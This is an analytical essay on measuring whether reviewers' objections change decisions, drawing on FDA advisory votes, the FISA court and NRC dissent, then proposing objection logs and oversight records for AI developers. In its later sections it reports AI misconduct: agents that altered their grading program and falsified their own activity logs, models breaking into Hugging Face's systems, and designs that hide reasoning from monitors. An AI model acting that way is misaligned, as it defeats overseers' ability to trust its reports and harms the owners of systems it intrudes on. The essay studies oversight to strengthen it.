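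Repetition makes the biggest difference to the probability that an overseer is powerless. If an outsider follows the overseer's objections from the start and sees the company overrule each one, the probability is 76% after the first override, 91% after the second and 97% after the third. It rises far more slowly if the outsider learns of the overrides through the news. It is then 62% after two overrides and takes five to reach 78%, about the same as after one override that the outsider did not learn of that way.

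These figures depend on each override being a separate test of the overseer. The six launch waivers that Lawrence Mulloy of NASA granted in a row before Challenger are not six independent pieces of evidence, because each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. Three overrides in one week, all made to meet the same launch date, might be little more evidence of a weak overseer than one. Three overrides over several years, on different products and under different executives, would be hard to explain unless the overseer was weak.

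## How often objections change decisions at drug, surveillance and nuclear authorities

Measuring how often objections succeed requires records that include objections nobody leaked to reporters. Three US authorities keep such records, though their quality varies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its outside advisers' votes on drugs, a surveillance court reports how often it changes or refuses the government's requests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps files on formal dissent by its staff.

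### Advisers' votes on new drugs

Before the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it can present the evidence to a committee of outside experts and some patient, community and industry members. The committee usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result. A vote against approval is an advisory objection to a drug, made on a known date in answer to a written question.

For *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) went through the minutes of 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and checked the FDA's response to each vote twice, a year later and on 30 November 2022. At 219 of the meetings, the committee voted on whether to approve a new drug. The vote was in favour 149 times, against 66 times and tied four times.

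| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA did not approve after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

Whether the FDA or its advisers look more cautious depends on the date chosen. After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved eight that they didn't. By November 2022, it was still holding back only five drugs that they supported and had approved 20 that they didn't. According to Daval and colleagues, an earlier analysis of votes from 2008 to 2015, which followed each drug for only a year, found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time and was usually the stricter side when it did. The two studies seem to disagree about how strict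 the FDA is compared with its advisers, but much of the difference may come from how long they followed each drug.

A long delay between a negative vote and an approval also makes it harder to call the approval an override, because new trial results may have arrived in the meantime, and the FDA should consider them. The median delay was 700 days when the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. Of the 66 negative votes, 40 had not led to approval by the end of the study. In six cases the committee met again and changed its mind, which is closer to a withdrawn objection than an overruled one. In the other 20, the FDA approved the drug with the negative vote still standing, but the totals don't show how many of those approvals rested on new evidence.

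A few individual cases are clearer. Advisers voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results were available, but the FDA approved both without waiting. When advisers wanted to defer a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, the FDA waited for the trial results but never asked for the advisers' view of them.

The table shows that a year after the vote, 88% of the drugs the committees had voted against were unapproved, compared with 15% of those they had supported. This difference of 73 percentage points is not Dahl's measure of power, because the two groups of drugs were different to begin with. Committees vote against drugs with weak evidence, and the FDA's own staff would probably have turned many of those down anyway. Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the advisers may be good at predicting the FDA's decisions, or that the FDA may organise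 a committee to favour the decision it wants.

The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that over half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, and just 6% in 2021. The FDA could therefore keep following nearly 90% of votes while its advisers stopped reviewing most new drugs. A literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, says that the agency avoids calling advisers back before controversial reversals in order to protect its reputation. The vote counts can't establish that motive, since meetings are expensive to prepare and the FDA may just have become more selective about holding them.

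### Aducanumab

The best-known override of recent years concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether a single favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, when a second, nearly identical trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different basis, accelerated approval, which lets it accept a biological marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit if the company later runs a trial to confirm that benefit. The marker here was the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, and the committee had not voted on whether that was good enough. The FDA therefore overruled the advisers on approval, but it also partly changed the question they had answered. Three of the advisers resigned. One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim,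 is a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues, although its counts come from public records.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then largely refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. A drug can fail commercially for reasons unrelated to whether it works, so aducanumab's failure does not prove that the committee was right.

A table of votes counts the FDA's approval of aducanumab as one disagreement, with the same weight as the approval of a blood-pressure pill after a split committee vote. Daval and colleagues cite the aducanumab case as an example of how overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage an agency's reputation. The public could judge the FDA's justification because the agency had to hold the committee's meeting in public.

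### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. It works in secret and usually hears only from the government. Unlike the FDA's advisers, it has a veto, because the government needs its order to proceed.

For decades the court hardly ever used that veto. In 2000 it approved 1,012 applications, modified one and denied none, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC. The Washington Times (2018) reported 21 rejections in roughly 40 years, which had earned the court a reputation as a "rubber stamp". In 2017 the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part.

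Part of that jump probably comes from a change in counting. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court has doubts, the government can drop the proposal or revise it before filing a final version. The Justice Department's yearly figures cover final applications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that a 2015 law required the courts to publish their own figures, which also count proposals the government abandoned after learning that the court would refuse them. The 21 earlier rejections appear to come from the older kind of count, so some of the 2017 refusals may be of a kind not previously counted.

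A letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives two counts for 2025. The first covers 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight (3%) with modifications. The second is the courts' own count and covers 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. It therefore changed or refused 39% of the proposed applications, but fully denied only 1%.

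The two counts differ even more for government applications for court orders that make companies hand over business records. The Justice Department reported that the court modified none of the three applications in 2025, while the courts reported that it modified all three.

The Justice Department says the second set of figures reflects a "robust interaction" between the government and the court. It has a point, because a count of denials leaves out changes made before the court rules.

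But a modification can be large or small. The changes that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts treats as substantive include shortening the surveillance, changing the description of the target, tightening the rules on handling the information collected, and adding a requirement to report back. A court that asked for an extra report in 82 cases would produce the same total as one that halved the length of 82 wiretaps. The figures also leave out cases where the court's questions lead the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order.

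The figures also don't measure how good the applications were to begin with. The court changed or refused 26% of requests in 2024 (79 of 307) and 39% of the same kinds of request in 2025. The increase may be due to stricter judges or to carelessness by the government's lawyers. The lawyers could also ask for more than they need because they expect the court to trim it, while other requests never reach the court because officials expect a refusal.

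Almost nobody argues against the government in this court, which is a better argument for calling it a rubber stamp than the low number of denials. The court can appoint outside lawyers to advise it, but it and its appeal court made only seven appointments in 2024, when there were 352 applications. A judge who hears only the government's side can catch errors in an application but is less likely to notice what the government has left out. Counting modifications can't show whether the court should have approved the surveillance that it did.

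An appeal court can also reverse the court's changes. In 2002 the court modified two applications, the government appealed, and the appeal court reversed the disputed parts. EPIC records this in a footnote, so someone who totalled only the column of modifications would count both modifications as successes for the court.

### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its staff can formally dissent in two ways. They can file a non-concurrence on a draft before the agency adopts it, or a differing professional opinion, which in effect asks the agency to reverse a position it has already taken.

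A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the procedure for these opinions in detail, although the agency revised it in March 2026. The employee normally talks to managers first and, if that fails, fills in a form describing the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing, the importance for safety, and what might happen if the agency changes nothing. A panel, usually of three people, then examines the case. The employee may propose panel members, and one of those proposed should be chosen.

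The panel first writes a short summary of the employee's concerns and asks the employee to agree to it, which helps prevent the objection from being redefined. The panel then reports to a senior manager, who doesn't have to follow its advice but must explain the decision in writing. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, in some offices, to the commissioners.

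The weak point is that the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, so a manager judges whether their own staff were wrong. The panel's independence helps only if that manager listens to it.

The NRC keeps the file on each opinion for 30 years. It may release a file to the public, with sensitive parts removed, if the employee asks and management agrees, but files on withdrawn opinions stay internal. The NRC encourages managers to settle disputes informally in the first few weeks, and an employee who gets what he or she wants at that stage withdraws the opinion. The published cases would therefore leave out some of the programme's quickest successes.

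### Filings without a success rate

The NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. It had issued decisions on 24, and one employee had withdrawn theirs. A later NRC poster, *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, charts the number of filings each year. These figures show that staff use the process and that most cases are resolved, but not how often the agency accepted an opinion.

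*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, shows why a success rate is hard to find. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. The agency's tracking data was enough to confirm that cases took too long, but not to test the other concerns. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the FDA also have dissent procedures, but measured them only through staff surveys.

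The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal hearing and a reply. That is a respectable purpose, but it means the NRC has little need to measure how often dissents change decisions. Employees who had filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided the cases worried mostly about how much time it took.

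The closest thing to a measure of results is a much older report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). Auditors interviewed 27 employees with experience of an earlier version of the process. Nine believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue, but this isn't a success rate, since an issue can be addressed and rejected, and people who lost may judge the process harshly. Eighteen said they would use the process again. The auditors also found that the agency had no accurate list of its cases and that some staff strongly believed filing one would damage their careers. In one case, an office director accepted a panel's recommendations but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them, so the case would have looked like a partial success in a record that covered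 only decisions.

Two later cases come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC. In *NRC's Decision Making*, Lochbaum (2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC approved both requests, and members of its staff filed formal opinions against the approvals. Lochbaum's subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", gives his view of the answer they received. The opinions were unlikely to stop the reactor, because the NRC has traditionally allowed itself 135 business days, about six months, to decide an opinion, and the longest extension lasted two months.

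The other case, at the Cooper plant in Nebraska, shows that dissenters don't always want more caution. An employee argued that the NRC had penalised the owner for breaking requirements that did not exist. According to UCS's *Obstruction of Injustice*, a panel confirmed the employee's points in April 2018, but by August there was no public sign that the regional office had corrected anything. Four months is not long for a government agency, and the correction may have come later.

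Since March 2026 the NRC has aimed to decide a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else until it is finished. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that employees used the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant".

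Faster reviews could give objections more influence. Under the new timetable, the Palo Verde objectors might have had an answer while the reactor was still running on one generator. But three or four weeks may be too short for a complicated engineering question, since the old rules gave a panel 75 business days just to write its report. The NRC will also screen each case for its importance to safety and spend less effort on those it ranks low. Employees often file opinions because managers have underestimated a danger, and the screening could repeat that mistake before anyone has examined the evidence.

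## How to record whether objections change what is released

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has handled formal dissents for decades, but its published figures don't show how often they succeed. An AI developer could avoid that problem by logging every objection in the same nine fields. Here is an entry for the hypothetical coding agent that misused passwords in 4 of every 1,000 test jobs.

| Field | Entry |
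|---|---|
| Date filed | 20 February, before the release planned for 1 March |
| Objector's role | Head of the review group |
| Change requested | No release until the agent misuses passwords in at most 1 of 1,000 test jobs |
| Ground and severity | Security, serious |
| Decision owner | The chief executive, by name |
| Written answer | 25 February: accepts the limit and postpones the launch |
| Outcome | Upheld (delay) |
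| What the company released | Version 1.1 on 10 April, at 0.6 in 1,000 by the original count |
| Later check | 10 July: version 1.2 went out at 2 in 1,000, so the outcome is now "reversed" |

The objection has to request a specific change, because a company could claim to have addressed vague "concerns about passwords" by adding a warning to the manual. The head of the review group should also grade the severity of her objection when she files it, because a decision owner who has overruled her will want it to look minor.

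The decision owner has to be a person, not a committee. Outsiders still don't know who approved the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and a log like this would have recorded that person's name.

A written answer to an objection shows whether the decision owner dealt with the objection or just with the timetable. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about a warning that had come months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the answer from above was that only quick testing would keep the launches on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That reply explains the schedule but doesn't show whether anyone thought the monitoring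 was good enough. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

Staff should add each new outcome with its date and keep the old one, so that the agent's entry shows both "upheld" in April and "reversed" in July. Someone other than the decision owner should repeat the original test whenever a new version comes out. Testing only on launch day would miss a fault that returns in the next version, as OpenAI's problem with honest reporting partly did in GPT-6.2 Astra.

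### Reviews that never took place

If a company bypasses its reviewers, they have no objection to record, so the log has to start from a list of releases rather than a list of objections. For each release, someone checks whether any outside user got access before the reviewers finished, as happened with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. If so, they open a separate bypass entry that records who granted access and whatever the reviewers concluded afterwards.

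Releases that bypass review shouldn't count toward the success rate of objections, because reviewers might not have objected to them. But anyone who publishes the rate should publish the number of bypasses next to it. A company that sends only five of its 15 releases to review, and acts on all five objections, has a success rate of 100% even though nobody reviewed the other ten releases.

The list of releases also shows how often the company delays or changes a release when nobody objects. Calculating Dahl's measure of power requires this number, which a file of objections doesn't contain.

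### Decision records in *Who Can Say No?*

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a similar record for every consequential decision about a frontier AI system, written before anyone acts on the decision. The record would identify the decision-maker and the source of the evidence, describe any earlier challenge, and state whether anyone could still halt or reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later.

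An independent supervisor inside the company would read the full record. The public would get a summary with the decision owner's name, whether anyone had challenged the decision, and the result. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names secret so that junior staff could object without being punished for it, but would not keep secret the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

The proposal sensibly covers far more than launches. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and earlier ones, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it almost inevitable. But if a company tried to record everything, staff would probably fill in forms without thinking. The company could start with releases, internal use and the choice of required tests.

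Unlike the nine-field log, which tracks an objection, Rosenbacke and colleagues' record tracks a decision and has no separate field for the change the objector wanted. A reader could therefore learn that the company changed its plan after an objection without learning whether it did what the objector asked.

They also argue that a company should publish how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many it stopped. They think the number that changed after a challenge is the most informative about control. The number of stops is ambiguous because frequent stops can mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier work was careless.

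The paper gives reasons for its design but no evidence that it works. Its appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line, but presents them as illustrations, not proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's claim about measurement is easier to check, because checking it requires only a set of numbers.

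### Forty objections

Suppose a developer's reviewers file 40 objections in three years, ten of which they grade as serious. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Serious | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Company added a safeguard | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Company delayed the release | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Company blocked the release | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Objector withdrew | 0 | 2 | 2 |
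| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Half of the objections (20 of 40) changed the outcome, but only 5% (2 of 40) blocked a release. Someone who counted only blocks would miss 18 of the 20 changes and conclude that the reviewers had little effect. So far the example supports Rosenbacke and colleagues.

The company changed course after 60% of the lesser objections (18 of 30) but only 20% of the serious ones (2 of 10). It readily adds a filter or a warning but rarely moves a launch date. The overall rate of 50% obscures this difference, so a count of changes can overstate the influence of objections as badly as a count of blocks can understate it.

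Some of the 12 added safeguards may also be weaker than the changes reviewers requested. If a reviewer asked for a two-month delay and the company added a pop-up warning instead, it upheld the objection only in part. Comparing each requested change with the actual release would show how often this happened.

The two withdrawn objections could count as changing a release or not, depending on why the reviewers withdrew them. If both withdrew because the engineers had fixed the fault, the company changed 22 of 40 releases, or 55%. If their managers pressured them to withdraw, the figure stays at 50%. The difference is small with only two withdrawals, but a reader could learn very little from a log with 15 until someone had asked the objectors why they withdrew.

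Finally, some of those releases would have changed without an objection. If the company delays or alters 20% of comparable releases that nobody objects to, objections raise the chance of a change by about 30 percentage points, not 50.

### How little a dozen objections can prove

Most developers would have far fewer than 40 entries at first. Suppose reviewers object 12 times and lose every time. Luck could explain much of that record, even if the reviewers have some power. If each objection has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of losing all 12 is (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.22 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). So by the usual 95% standard, the log is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

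When every objection has lost, 3 divided by the number of objections approximates this upper limit. The result is a little too high for 12 objections (25%) and very close for larger numbers. Showing that the true rate is below 5% takes 59 straight losses, or about six years of dissents at the nuclear regulator's pace of about ten a year.

Even the log of 40 objections gives imprecise rates. Its 50% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%, and its 5% rate of blocks with one from 0.6% to 17%. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. If one company's reviewers win 3 of 12 objections and another's win 6 of 12, a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time even if both had the same true rate of 37.5%. A ranking of AI developers based on such figures would mostly reflect chance.

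The arithmetic is also valid only if the objections are independent, and objections about the same launch rarely are. With so few cases, reading the written answers is usually more informative than calculating a percentage.

### Gaming the log

Once outsiders judge a company by its log, managers have a reason to improve the numbers without changing any decisions. The easiest way is to encourage objections that are easy to accept. If the company in the example above received 40 more objections, all about the wording of a safety document, and accepted them all, its success rate would rise from 50% to 75%. The company should therefore report serious objections separately, and someone outside the product team should confirm each severity grade before the decision owner answers. The success rate for serious objections would then stay at 2 out of 10 despite the added complaints.

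Another trick is to log dissent after the decision. The objection may be real, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the log then shows that the company heard the objection, not that it could have changed anything. To prevent this, the release system could block a model's release until the decision owner has answered every open entry.

To make altered entries detectable, the company could send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each evening. This is a short string of characters calculated from the log's full text. It reveals nothing about the contents, but changing even one word of an old entry would change the fingerprint. If OpenAI's board had fingerprinted its notes this way, the argument over whether Holden Karnofsky voted against the capped-profit plan or abstained would at least have started from a text that everyone accepted.

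Objections that people settle before anyone files them are harder to deal with, because they leave no entry in the log. The log can therefore omit one of a reviewer's best results, as when the reviewer mentions a fault in conversation and the engineers fix it that afternoon. It can also omit cases where a manager pressures a reviewer not to object.

A developer could require every reviewer to answer "go" or "no-go", once when the test results arrive and again before release, rather than rely on people to come forward. Flight directors ask every station the same question before a rocket launch. If a reviewer says "no-go" on Monday and "go" on Thursday, the developer should log what changed in between. Someone outside management could also ask reviewers once a year, in confidence, which objections they had dropped.

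These measures don't detect reviewers who have stopped checking. A log with no objections could mean that the models are excellent or that everyone approves whatever they receive. The developer can find out by running a drill in which it submits a candidate that should fail. For the coding agent, engineers could prepare a version that misuses passwords in 6 of every 1,000 jobs and submit it through the normal process. One board member and one outside evaluator would know about the drill, and a technical lock would keep the version from reaching users. The drill shows whether reviewers find the fault and object, whether the decision owner stops the release, and how long each step takes.

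Government agencies already run such exercises. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US State Department practises sending urgent warnings to top officials, with a target of under ten minutes. A similar exercise might have helped OpenAI before 20 September 2026, when it took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alarm.

Failing a drill is strong evidence of a weak process, but passing one is weaker evidence of a good process. A chief executive loses no customers by blocking a fake release, and one who suspects a drill will be more careful than usual. Drills are best for testing the reviewers and procedures, but real cases are needed to test whether the decision owner would give up something valuable.

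### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff also stop logging objections if they think they could be fired for it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had warned internally against new model designs that might be more capable but harder to monitor, because the models would write down less of their reasoning. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and had argued that METR might not get enough access.

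In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust.

The fullest account of the investigation is a Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, the company began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt,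 an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the incident. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "nothing was put in writing" and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

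OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says that she had the access for recruiting work, that she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that she reported her mistake after opening a sensitive message by accident. A company spokeswoman then told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang was accused of doing wrong.

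Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR's embedded researchers. Disappearing messages are a poor choice for anyone who may later need to prove what they said, although Korbak calls them standard security practice in Silicon Valley. But a company that has found a clear violation can usually tell the employee in writing what it was. There may be legal reasons for saying little in public, but they don't explain why the three researchers, by their own account, never received a written explanation.

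The effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on what they can see. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be rational, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a memo in which a research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it, and that the rules on outside work will be an early test.

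Fear can also make a company's log look better. In the example of 40 objections, reviewers won two of the ten serious ones. Suppose that, after a colleague is dismissed, they don't raise six of the eight they would have lost. The log then contains four serious objections, two of them successful, so the success rate rises from 20% to 50%. A rising rate is a good sign only if the number of objections hasn't fallen.

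To protect objectors, a developer could require a board committee to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently filed a serious objection, with written reasons, before the dismissal took effect. Some employees might object just to delay being fired, but keeping the review to a week or two would limit what they gain. The company could also compare objectors' pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues, since most retaliation is milder than dismissal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a surrogate argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous. In a small team everyone may still guess who objected, so a published log should use broad categories of role.

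Outside assessors are only a partial alternative. Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can contact the assessors, but OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. A reviewer would still find it difficult to tell the assessors privately about an overruled objection.

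### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to keep and publish several kinds of safety information, but not a count of objections. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer's published framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. A developer could meet all these publishing duties without mentioning that its own reviewers had advised against the release.

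The law also protects some whistleblowers, starting on 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The protection covers only certain employees (Mayer Brown, 2025, a law firm). Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), says it applies when they tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law probably doesn't protect an engineer who objects that a chatbot flatters its users, or someone who takes a concern to METR, which is neither a regulator nor the employer.

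From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures that covered employees make under the law. The report will probably be the first official count of safety warnings from inside AI companies, but it won't include ordinary objections that stay within the company.

The European Union asks more directly how a company reached its decision. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for developers of general-purpose AI, commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement, sets out the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and describes how they made the decision, including whether and how independent outside evaluators influenced it. The passage does not specifically require them to report objections from their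 own staff, although it would be hard to describe the decision honestly without mentioning those objections.

The code also bars signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators who test their models after release, if the evaluators follow certain rules. Companies normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

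No major AI developer appears to publish how often its reviewers have objected to a release or stopped one. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but one announced case doesn't show how many objections failed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also decide what it learns about objections. Researchers have neglected the subject too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, left recording and reporting out of their long survey to keep it manageable.

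A company could publish the figures now without revealing anything about its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer even a statement that it had never stopped anything to another description of a process. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish, because the first to do so would look worse than competitors that published nothing, even if its reviewers had more power than theirs.

### When AI helps to build and test its successor

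All of this assumes that people run the tests, write the answers and have time to read them. When a developer uses its current model to build the next one, the log needs extra fields.

The first addition to each entry should be the source of the evidence, including which model ran a test, which one graded it and what a person checked. The activity logs should come from a separate monitoring system, never from the agent under test. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs before the July break-in. An objection based on falsified logs would be too weak, or nobody would make it.

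People can recheck a random sample, but a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If they recheck 59 results and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. That isn't nearly good enough for the coding agent, whose limit is 1 misuse in 1,000 jobs. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found. Reviewers would do better to pick the riskiest results as well as a random sample, and to have an unrelated model grade both again.

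AI can also draft the decision owner's answer. This can be acceptable, and Rosenbacke and colleagues used chatbots to help draft their own paper. But a model can write a fluent two-page reply in seconds, even to an objection that the decision owner never read. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn that documenting "due consideration" can become a substitute for changing a decision, and automatic drafting makes such documents almost effortless to produce. The log should therefore state who or what drafted the answer. The decision owner should add, without help, the fact that settled the matter and what evidence would have led to the opposite decision. The objector should then record whether the answer addressed the objection.

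If AI reviewers file objections, the log should count them separately from those of human reviewers. One model could raise thousands of small points in an afternoon, and a company that accepted most of them would have a high overall acceptance rate even if it had accepted no objections from humans.

Speed is the harder problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two "clocks" for each new generation of model: the time to build it, from the start of training until it is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to check it. A separate independent body would define beforehand what counts as a completed review. The clocks are a warning sign of "review debt", which grows when a company starts on the next model before important questions about the last one are answered. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim that the check has to be shorter than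 the build.

Suppose a company builds a model every four weeks, the pace that OpenAI would treat as one sign of fully automated AI research, and a proper review takes six weeks. The first model is ready in week 4 and its review ends in week 10. By then the first model has already helped to build a second, which was ready in week 8. After a year, the company has built 13 models and its one review team has checked eight. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two weeks after the next model was finished, so even a correct objection could come too late to keep a faulty model from shaping its successor.

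An objection to the release therefore comes too late, so the log needs an entry for when a model starts work on its successor. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. Under the EU's code, signatories are already asked to report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so European regulators should receive part of this information.

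The company would also have to decide in advance which checks must be finished before that work begins. If it waited for the full six-week review each time, a generation would take ten weeks instead of four, and it would build about five models a year instead of 13. Few companies would accept that while their competitors carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and ask a single company only to publish its rule and its clocks. A binding rule would need a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed.

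AI might shorten the check as well as the build. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported in October that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the Hugging Face break-in. In the real incident, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July. The replay was an easier test because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. If automated review cuts the check from six weeks to two, the published clock should show how much of those two weeks people spent on the check.
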